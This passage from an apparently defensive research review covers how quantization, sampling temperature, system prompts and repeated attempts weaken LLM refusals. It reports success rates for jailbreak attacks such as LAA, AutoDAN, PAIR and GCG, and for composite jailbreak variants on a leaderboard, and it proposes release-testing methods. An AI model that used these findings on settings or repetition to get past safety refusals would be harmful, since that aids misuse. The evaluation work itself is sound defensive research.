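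This result is consistent with the threshold model, because compression could move harmful requests closer to the threshold without rotating the refusal direction. Kaya found partial support for this explanation by measuring how far the activations lay along that direction. Under prefill, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's activations lay less far along it than the original's, which fits its extra compliance. Under jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama's activations lay slightly farther along it than the original's, which fits its extra refusals. But position along this direction evidently doesn't fully explain compliance. The activations of some other Qwen versions moved almost as far toward compliance without those models becoming more compliant. Doubling Llama's rounding error also moved its activations toward compliance, even though it made the model refuse much more.

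Kaya's success rates allow another rough test of the threshold model. Without prefill, the 4-bit Llama complied with 4.4% of direct requests, compared with 6.4% for the original. This is a shift of about −0.4 in log-odds. The shift under jailbreak prompts was the same, as the model predicts. The match may be chance, because the two tests used different requests and the drop on direct requests was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

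Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit the assumption that compression shifts the log-odds of compliance equally for direct requests and jailbreak prompts. Compression raised its compliance with direct requests from 1.6% to 4.3%, a shift of about +1 in log-odds. The uncompressed model complied with about half of the jailbreak prompts in a preliminary test, so the same shift should have raised that rate by more than 20 points. In the main test, the rate fell by 2.3 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

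### Finding and repairing damaged copies

Kadadekar looked for a warning sign in the stock phrases that open most refusals. The copies that lost the most refusals also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways. His Refusal Template Stability Index combines four measures: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, how many different openings there are, how evenly the model uses them, and how long the refusals are. The index flagged all ten worrying copies and rated 23 of the 45 copies low-risk.

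He chose the cutoffs using the same 45 copies, so the index might do worse on others. Refitting the weights with one copy left out each time gave the same result, but this did not test the choice of measures or cutoffs. Counting different openings, without the other measures, caught nine of the ten. The index also saves less work than it seems to, because a developer has to send the copy harmful requests to compute it, and could have a judge check the replies directly.

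Another approach is to protect safety during compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the model before rounding to keep its output close to that of the safety-trained original and away from that of the base model, which had no safety training. The method needs no harmful examples. With 4-bit weights and activations, its version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5 for the best existing method and 62.6 for the original.

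A model's score on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, can change without a similar change in its refusals. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed the same model with GPTQ, its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its attack success rate on one list of harmful requests rose by only 0.6 points. *Q-realign* (2026) also uses the compression step, but to undo damage from earlier fine-tuning. It learns settings for each layer that restore distinctions fine-tuning had blurred in the activations.

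Q-resafe repairs a model's safety after compression. It sends the same prompts to the original and the compressed copy, marks the original's reply as better, and uses preference optimization to move the copy toward it. To preserve the copy's other abilities, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. For a 4-bit copy of Llama 2, updating 60% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 hours on one processor, while updating 20% reduced it to 13.9%. The initial 42.2% is almost the same as the QLoRA copy's rate, so retraining probably caused much of the damage that Q-resafe repaired.

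Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by leaving 60% of the weights uncompressed at 16 bits, choosing those that most strongly affect fairness and safety compared with general ability. For an AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the attack success rate on one list of English prompts from 9.0% to 7.3%. The share of safe replies to harmful requests in Korean rose from 10% to 66%, although it was only 15% for the original model. Preserving weights can't restore safety that the original never had, so the remaining rounding errors must have made this copy refuse more often or give other replies that the judge counted as safe.

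The method also loses most of the benefit of compression, because keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit copy needs about 8.5, and none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. With that setting, Llama's attack success rate on the English list was 6.7%, lower than with 60% protected, but its SafetyBench score was 2.7 points below the original model's.

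## Decoding settings and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning, quantization and steering change the probabilities that a model gives to its possible replies. Decoding settings change only how software uses those probabilities to pick a reply, so a host can adjust the settings in seconds. Adjusting them affects whether the same prompt can get a different reply next time, which matters because an attacker can keep asking. It has no consistent effect on how often a single attempt succeeds.

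### How software picks a reply

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely next token. Otherwise it draws at random, and the temperature, *T*, controls the odds. If the model gives each token *i* a raw score zᵢ, then:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ / T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens from its unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly, higher ones spread the choice more evenly, and a temperature of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, while top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens.

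Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, and the model gives refusal a probability of 98% and compliance 2%:

| Setting | Chance that the reply opens with compliance |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.04% |
| Temperature 1 | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95 | 0% |

In the last row, refusal alone passes the 95% cutoff, so the software discards the other opening.

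Greedy decoding can hide a large loss of safety margin. If fine-tuning raised the chance of compliance in this example from 2% to 40%, the model would still refuse every time under greedy decoding, so a developer who tested it that way would see no change. A product running the model at a temperature of 1 would comply with two in five such requests. Above 50%, greedy decoding overstates the compliance rate, because the model then complies every time.

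### Changing only the settings

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that trying different decoding settings could get harmful replies from open safety-trained models without any change to the prompt. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), Vega, Huang and colleagues point out that this attack needs only control of the settings, which is also available for some closed models through an API. Ordinary chat apps usually don't give users this control.

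Searching over settings also means making repeated attempts, so a successful search doesn't show that any particular setting is dangerous. Chen and colleagues tried each request with 49 combinations of temperature, top-p and top-k, which gave the model 49 chances to fail. In their illustration, Llama 2 refused a request at its default temperature of 0.9 and complied at 0.7. With random sampling, the reply might have changed even at the same temperature.

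The target model's temperature has a modest effect when the number of attempts stays the same. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four black-box attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Some of that change may be noise, since they describe their evaluation set as having only ten prompts. The judge's temperature mattered more. When a jailbreak had to be judged harmful ten times in a row to count, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that unfolds over several messages, from 86% to 32%.

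The effect of temperature also varies between model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but made no discernible difference to the Mistral-based ones.

The threshold model predicts that a higher temperature will raise compliance with requests that a model usually refuses. In Larsen's tests of direct requests, however, a temperature of 1 produced the lowest compliance, 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some replies at this setting were too incoherent to help anyone. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,000 times each. Success peaked near a temperature of 1, then dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the replies stopped making sense.

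### Quantization and temperature together

A host that compresses a model to save money may also raise its temperature to make replies less repetitive. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a factorial experiment, which tests combinations of settings instead of changing one at a time, on whether these two changes amplify each other. The experiment covered nine models from six families, three precisions (the 16-bit originals, 8-bit GPTQ copies and 4-bit AWQ copies) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models scored about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

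Reducing the models' precision to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was already the least safe. Its rate almost doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%.

The joint effect of the two settings was not consistently larger than the sum of their separate effects. Prasad and Pal's interaction index, which is negative when the joint effect is smaller than that sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

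This is the most direct evidence on whether two ordinary deployment changes amplify each other, and it is reassuring about average rates. It is weaker evidence on whether either change compounds with a prompt attack, because the experiment combines one host setting with another. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies were also made with different compression methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of bits from the effect of the method. A low starting rate can also hide a loss of safety margin. SmolLM3-3B's rise is a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds, which would raise a compliance rate of 1% to only 2.4%.

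Temperature affected consistency much more than it affected the average success rate. The more vulnerable models' decisions became far less stable as the temperature rose, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal's measure of changed decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1. They recommend that anyone making safety claims about a model at a high temperature should sample several replies to each request.

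### Verdicts that change with the seed

Larsen's experiment with direct requests, which showed that verdicts can change even without random sampling, also covered three higher temperatures. The five runs at each temperature used different random seeds, which determine the software's random draws. A judge labeled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label over the 20 runs. Within the runs at a single temperature, the average share of requests with more than one label was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

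Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose verdict changed across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Consistency also varied with the subject of the request. At least five of the 20 verdicts differed from the majority for 89.3% of copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. A benchmark with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look much less consistent than a self-harm benchmark would.

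For Llama-3.1-8B, a single greedy reply matched the majority verdict over five seeds 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single reply at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding gives more repeatable verdicts, but they may not apply to a product that uses sampling.

### The system prompt as another setting

A deployed model usually receives a system prompt, text from the host that sets its role before a user writes anything. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the condition created by such text or by earlier conversation the model's "operational state". They tested seven models with no system prompt and with each of five system prompts that described a personality, such as a conscientious or sociable person, and didn't mention safety. They prepared each attack against the model without a system prompt, then sent it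 unchanged under every condition. They tested 50 requests and used greedy decoding so that sampling could not cause the differences between conditions.

No version complied with any direct request, but attack success rates varied widely. One attack, LAA, uses the model's token probabilities to search for text to add to a request. It succeeded on 2% of requests against the smaller Llama 2 model without a system prompt and on 58% with the conscientious personality prompt. That prompt caused no failures on direct requests, so the expected rate would be 2% if the effects of the prompt and the attack were additive or independent. Personality prompts could also protect a model. The agreeable one lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

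The danger of the conscientious personality depends on the attack and the requests. On the same Llama 2 model, it changed the success rates of PAIR and AutoDAN by no more than 4 points. Its effect on LAA persisted on a larger version of the same request list, where the success rate rose from 1.5% to 53.9%, but on two other lists LAA never succeeded against this model, with or without a personality. Park and colleagues also report that at least one of the five personalities helped the attacker in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. That count overstates the danger, because the highest of five noisy results will often exceed the original by chance.

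Ordinary role prompts also had large effects. Across 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as those for an English tutor or a data analyst, LAA's success rate on the smaller Llama 2 ranged from 10% to 86%. An app developer could easily write a similar prompt without suspecting that it affected safety.

Park and colleagues then varied the temperature on that model. LAA's success rate without a system prompt rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, while its rates for the different personalities moved closer together. AutoDAN's rates were close together at temperature 0 and spread out as the temperature rose. PAIR's rates showed no clear trend.

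Greedy decoding could produce LAA's pattern by exaggerating small differences between personalities. If a request has a 45% chance of compliance under one personality and 55% under another, greedy decoding always refuses under the first and always complies under the second, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives rates only 10 points apart. A request with a 20% chance of compliance would fail every time under greedy decoding but succeed on one try in five under sampling. This does not explain AutoDAN's pattern, for which Park and colleagues suggest that the attack's added text constrains the greedy reply so tightly that the personality hardly matters until sampling loosens the constraint.

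A node for "temperature 1" in an attack graph can't have a single probability unless it also specifies the system prompt and the type of attack.

### Two sources of randomness

An attacker who can't change the temperature can still get varied replies by varying the prompt. In 2024, Vega and colleagues tested 17 models on 25 versions of each harmful request, made with small random changes such as altered characters. Under greedy decoding, this raised success rates by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. Repeated attempts can therefore still work when every user is forced to use greedy decoding.

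They also combined random changes to the prompt with random sampling of the reply. For comparison, they sampled 25 replies to the unaltered request, giving the attacker the same number of tries. Adding random changes to the prompt usually made the attack less successful than sampling alone. Sampling already provided 25 different replies, and the altered text may have been harder for the model to interpret. However, one type of change made the attack more successful than sampling alone on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

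### A small weakness over many tries

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, shows how quickly a small chance per try, *p*, grows over *n* tries:

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |

If a small change to a model raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 2% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries rises from about 63% to 87%. A test that sends 400 requests once each would find about eight harmful replies instead of four, a difference that could easily happen by chance. A developer would need roughly 2,300 requests for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ordinary safety test can therefore miss a change that helps an attacker who tries many times.

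### Why the formula overstates success

When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula overestimates success over repeated attempts. Extra tries add nothing for easy requests that have already succeeded and little for the hardest ones.

Suppose the chance of success per try varies evenly between 0 and 2% over a list of requests, so the average is 1%. After 100 tries per request, the attacker has succeeded on 57% of the list, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance. After 1,000 tries, 5% of requests still have no success, compared with 0.004% if they were all equally difficult. Increasing the number of tries to 10,000 reduces the remainder only tenfold, to 0.5%.

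Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this slow improvement in general terms. On many request lists, the average success rate after *k* tries approximately follows a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. In the example above, *b* is 1. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the density of requests whose chance of success per try is close to *p* is proportional to p^(b − 1) for very small *p*. When *b* is smaller, more of the requests are nearly impossible and the attacker progresses more slowly.

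They checked this against earlier attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. Success on each request followed the simple formula, and average success against versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini followed a power law. Average success against Llama-3-8B rose faster than any power law. The attack eventually succeeded on every request for that model, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

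Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, provide measured rates for an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request:

| Model | Average success per try | Measured after 100 tries | Formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.28% | 62% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.32% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.39% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Direct requests show the same slowdown. Beyer and colleagues tested 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B and got at least one harmful reply to 46% of them within 50 tries each, and to 65% within 1,000. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the rate would have risen from 46% to almost 100% by 1,000 tries.

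A small change to the model helps an attacker with many tries most when it gives nearly impossible requests a low but realistic chance of success. Making easy requests easier raises the average success rate per attempt more noticeably, but it hardly changes how many requests eventually succeed.

### Equal averages with different risks

An attack can have the same single-try success rate on two versions of a model but very different success rates when the attacker repeats each request. Suppose one version always complies with 5% of requests and always refuses the rest. After trying each request 100 times, the attacker has succeeded on 5% of them. If another version has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try, the attacker succeeds on 99% of them after the same number of tries.

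Raising the temperature can make a model that always refuses or always complies with a given prompt behave more like one that complies some of the time. The modest changes in average attack success that Prasad and Pal report are therefore less reassuring than they look. Their interaction index shows that quantization and temperature don't systematically compound in their effect on average success rates, but the two could still compound for someone who makes 100 attempts.

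Beyer and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between two models. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama-3.1-8B after one reply per request, with attack success rates of 20% and 37% respectively. After 50 replies, Gemma looked less safe, with a rate of 87% against Llama's 79%. The same reversal could occur between an original model and its perturbed copy, so a host that expects repeated attacks has to compare the two models at a realistic number of tries.

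Automated attacks also succeed partly through repetition. When Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from successive steps of five such attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts as they went on. The other three still had more chances to succeed because they tried more prompts. If a perturbation makes one of these attacks more successful, it may have raised the model's chance of failure on each try without making the model especially vulnerable to the attack's wording.

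### Counting tries correctly

Larsen uses the 20 replies to each direct request to estimate how many tries an attacker would need. Among the 454 pairs of model and request with at least one compliant reply, the median estimate was two tries. These pairs were 13% of the total. The estimate also can't exceed 20, because a request that succeeded once in 20 runs gets an estimated 5% chance of success. Requests that need hundreds of tries are missing from the calculation.

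A more careful method keeps the results for each request separate. If *M* stored replies to a request include *s* successes, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes at least one success is:

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose *N* replies from *M*. If three of 100 replies are successes, a random selection of ten includes at least one success 27% of the time. Zhang and colleagues average this probability over all requests, so they don't have to assume that every request is equally difficult. The method can't estimate the chance of success for more than *M* tries, and a request with no success in 100 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 3% per try.

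The stored replies must also come from separate attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed. The replies differed only because of tiny variations in how the hardware processed them, so the experiment had effectively repeated a single attempt. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. They recommend counting the distinct replies to each request to catch this mistake.

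Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to flag a refusal by mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 refusals. In Vega and colleagues' comparison with human labels, the judge's false-positive rate was 2.4% for unaltered requests under greedy decoding. For one type of random change, it was 19.7% when a single flagged reply among 25 counted as a success. Requiring at least three flagged replies reduced that rate to 4.9%, but increased the share of sets with a compliant reply that the judge missed from 0% to 10.2%.

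## Testing the model that is actually deployed

Neither a quality score nor the size of a change reliably predicts how the change will affect refusals, so a host has to test the exact version users will reach, including its weights, precision, steering vector, system prompt and decoding settings. Kaya's method of comparing a quantized copy with its original suits a change to any of these, if the host also tests prompt attacks and repeated attempts.

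### A release test step by step

1. Record the exact configuration, including the model revision, the precision and every decoding setting.
2. Send the same requests to the original model and the changed one, using the same test software and the same judge.
3. Put a harmless change through the same test as a control.
4. Test direct requests, several types of prompt attack, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. At least one attack should adapt to the changed model's replies.
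5. Compare the two versions after one attempt per request and after as many attempts as a real attacker could make.
6. Choose in advance how large a rise in harmful replies would block the release.
7. Run the test again whenever the weights, steering, precision, decoding settings or system prompt change.

Researchers sometimes do not record exactly what they tested. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models through a commercial host but did not record the model revision, the precision or the hardware. If someone repeats the test and gets a different result, nobody will be able to tell whether the host had changed the model. The test software can also affect the result. According to *SafetyRepro* (2026), a model's score can differ materially depending on whether the software reads the model's written answer or compares the probabilities of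 the possible answers.

The right control depends on the change. For a 4-bit copy, the control can be an 8-bit copy. For fine-tuning, it can be a version trained on the original model's own answers. For steering or a new temperature, it can be a second run of the original with different random seeds. A random steering vector is a poor control because it can weaken refusals. Even a good control can seem to differ significantly from the original. One of Kaya's 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 points less often than its original, a difference that looked significant on its own (p = 0.027) but not after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

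A host shouldn't pass a model just because the test found no significant difference, since a small test rarely finds one. Kaya instead treats two versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Under prefill, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B met this standard using the judge model's labels. With the human labels, the intervals were too wide to determine whether the versions were equivalent.

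A 5-point limit is reasonable for a model that already complies with 45% of jailbreak prompts. For a model that complies with 2%, the same limit would let the rate more than triple, so a host might choose 2 points instead.

People can't label every reply, but they can focus on the informative ones. Kaya labeled every pair of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed between the original model and the 4-bit copy. He added 25 random pairs in which the judge had rated both replies harmful and 25 in which it had rated both harmless. He labeled all the pairs without knowing which version had produced each reply.

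### How many requests are enough

Suppose the original model complies with 2% of requests under some attack, and the host wants to catch a rise to 4%. With separate samples, the number of requests for each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests. A test with 400 requests, the size of the HarmBench version that Xiong and colleagues used, would detect the rise only about 38% of the time.

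Sending both versions the same requests can reduce the number needed. If 2% of requests go from refusal to compliance and none go the other way, about 400 are enough. If 3% go from refusal to compliance and 1% go the other way, about 780 are needed. Sending each of 400 requests three times gives the host less information than sending 1,200 different requests, because when the model always refuses a request, the host learns little more from three refusals than from one.

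Confirming that a safe model is safe also takes a fairly large test. If the true rate is still 2% after the change, testing each version on a separate sample of about 600 requests gives an 80% chance that the 90% interval will exclude a rise of 2 percentage points.

These calculations apply to one finished model, because repeating the same fine-tuning can produce a noticeably safer or less safe model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that most researchers run such experiments only once because of the cost, so published results are a poor substitute for testing the new model.

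### Too many combinations to test

A host with three fine-tuned models, four precisions, three steering settings and three temperatures has 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible configurations. Testing eight types of prompt attack on each would take 864 tests.

Software testers face the same problem and often use pairwise designs, which include every pair of settings at least once. Here the minimum is 12 configurations, because there are 12 pairs of a fine-tuned model and a precision. The following design reaches that minimum. Each cell gives a steering setting and a temperature:

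| Precision | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None, 0 | Helpfulness, 0.7 | JSON, 1 |
| 8-bit | Helpfulness, 1 | JSON, 0 | None, 0.7 |
| 4-bit, first method | JSON, 0.7 | None, 1 | Helpfulness, 0 |
| 4-bit, second method | Helpfulness, 0 | JSON, 0.7 | None, 1 |

Running all eight attacks on all 12 configurations takes 96 tests instead of 864. Treating the attack as a fifth setting would reduce the number further, but most pairs of settings would then be tested against only some of the attacks. The omitted tests are needed to show whether changes to a model help an attacker.

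The design covers only 48 of the 135 possible combinations of three settings. If a model became unsafe only with a particular fine-tune, precision and steering vector together, the test would probably miss it. Such cases are plausible, since Park and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended on both the system prompt and the attack. The design also tests only the listed values, so it could miss a problem at a steering strength between two of them.

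In ordinary software, pairwise testing works best when a bad pair of settings always causes a visible failure. In a language model, a bad pair may only raise the jailbreak success rate from 2% to 4%, and another setting in the same configuration may lower it. A host should therefore use pairwise testing to look for risky configurations among those it might offer, then run the full release test on each one it ships.

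### Combining prompt attacks

Attackers can combine techniques too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research organization, builds tests from these combinations. FAR.AI starts with 67 single techniques, called primitives. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 add something such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 disguise or transform the content, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. A composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with all its details filled in.

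There are more than 100 million valid variants. The researchers generated 1,000 at random and had an experienced tester choose another 500. They then used a three-stage funnel to avoid running every variant on all 360 harmful requests, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats:

1. Each variant faced eight requests in each of the five areas and advanced in an area if it worked on at least half.
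2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area, again with a cutoff of half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the area. A variant that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage took 60,000 tests per model, compared with 540,000 for running every variant on every request. These were the results for the newest models tested in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
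|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's variants. The expert's variants mostly exploited the same weak areas more effectively. Random combinations were therefore a good way to find where a model was weak, but they greatly understated what a skilled attacker could do there. Adding more techniques did not always help. Some primitives in the random variants made no difference or lowered the success rate, and Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation per variant because models often can't interpret text that has gone through several.

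The zeros are strong evidence against low-effort attacks of this kind, but they don't rule such attacks out. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the true share could still be about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people labeled, and the tests didn't include attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A model could also give harmful replies fairly often without any variant reaching the 75% cutoff.

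The leaderboard compares companies' models rather than original models with perturbed copies, but its results for two versions of Grok show why an updated model needs a new test. Under the expert's variants, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological threats fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose, so someone who tested only biological requests would have concluded that the new version was safer.

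The researchers ran most of the tests at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model work through a request at length before replying. They note that a higher setting generally makes models harder to jailbreak, so a product that uses a lower one to save money could be less safe than the leaderboard suggests.

A host could use the funnel to choose attacks for its own release test. It should search for attacks on both the original model and the changed one, because attacks chosen only for their success on the original will tend to look weaker on other models. To compare the two models, the host then needs new requests and a much larger sample, since eight requests are too few to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

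### Who has to test

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modifier used more than a third as much training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) as the original developer.

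If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

Light changes fall far below these thresholds because quantization takes little or no training, and steering or changing the temperature takes none. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, likewise treats a modification below the threshold as producing no new model. If the original provider quantizes its own model, however, the Commission regards the copy as the same model, so the provider's duties still cover it.

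The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make whoever does it a provider. Cursor's Composer 2 is a possible exception. eWeek reported that only a quarter of the computing used to make it went into the original Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original developer, or nine times the threshold. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its modification, and must carry out adversarial testing only if the model has systemic risk.

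Compute is easy to measure, but it poorly predicts how many refusals a modification will remove. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for its original training. Doing this to a very capable model might significantly change its systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. But the FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, which seems to exclude this case. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

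*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considered measuring behavior directly. It counts fine-tuning and quantization as changes to a model, but steering and sampling as changes to the surrounding system. On this view, the steered Llama 3 that Xiong and colleagues tested would still be the same model, even though it gave many more harmful replies.

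Pacchiardi and colleagues also prefer to compare capabilities. They recognize that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave that problem to future work. A capability comparison could easily miss a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Some developers of the most capable models have accepted stricter duties by signing the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They commit to a full risk assessment before they release a deliberate change that materially undermines their earlier case for the model's safety. The code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computation per reply. They don't include quantization, steering or temperature, but a company would have to assess these too if it had reason to think they had the same effect.

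This is a practical problem because a company often can't know whether a small change matters until it has tested it. Another commitment partly solves the problem by requiring each signatory's safety framework to define trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. A company could make every change of precision or steering a trigger point for the paired comparison, though the code doesn't require this. Signatories must also describe the versions of a model they offer and how the risks and safeguards differ between them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's standard far higher than current industry practice.

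The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. But its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

A fine-tuned model inside a hospital system or another high-risk product may also be subject to separate rules on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028 and that guidance on such modifications is still being prepared. For now, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models generally do not require a company that quantizes or steers someone else's chat model to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

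### The case against testing everything

Exhaustive testing would be expensive. At 1,140 requests per test, all 864 tests would produce about 985,000 replies, while the 96 in the pairwise design would produce about 109,000. Prasad and Pal scored about 322,000 replies in their study of quantization and temperature, so the pairwise design is realistic for a company with modest resources. With 100 attempts per request, however, even that design would produce almost 11 million replies, so a host might reserve repeated attempts for the configurations it ships and the attacks that worked best.

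A large test with adaptive attacks and human labels could take days. Holding back every change for that long would delay improvements, including fixes for known safety problems.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If none of the changes had any effect, 96 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about five significant results, two or three of them in the harmful direction. Correcting strictly for the number of tests would raise the required sample from 1,140 to about 2,700 requests per version. Retesting suspicious configurations on new requests usually takes less testing, and the expected number of harmless changes that fail both times is about 0.06.

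Quick screens can help a host decide what to test first. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a 10-to-40-second scan of a model's activations, followed by a test on 20 harmful requests that takes two or three minutes. Kadadekar's index of refusal openings is another option. These screens cannot replace a release test. A model that refuses all 20 requests could still comply with up to about 14% of similar requests, and Kaya found that activations did not reliably predict changes in compliance.

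Past results don't justify skipping the test either. Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals in most of Kadadekar's comparisons, but one of the six copies still failed his combined safety checks.

Offering fewer configurations may be the most effective way to reduce the amount of testing. A host that uses one precision, one steering setting and one temperature for its three fine-tuned models has three configurations to test instead of 108, so it can test each one properly. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows.

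## Safeguards outside the model and when they fail together

A release test can miss a small drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests, and an attacker who makes many attempts may find what the test missed. A host can add safeguards that keep working after the model's refusals have weakened. A second safeguard adds less protection the more often it misses the same attacks as the first.

### What a host can add

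A guard model can read the prompt, the reply, or both together. A prompt guard can stop a request before the host uses any compute on a reply, but it has to predict how the model would respond. A reply guard reads the harmful text itself and can stop it partway through. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) points out that some attacks are spread over several messages that look harmless. A guard that judges each message alone may miss these attacks.

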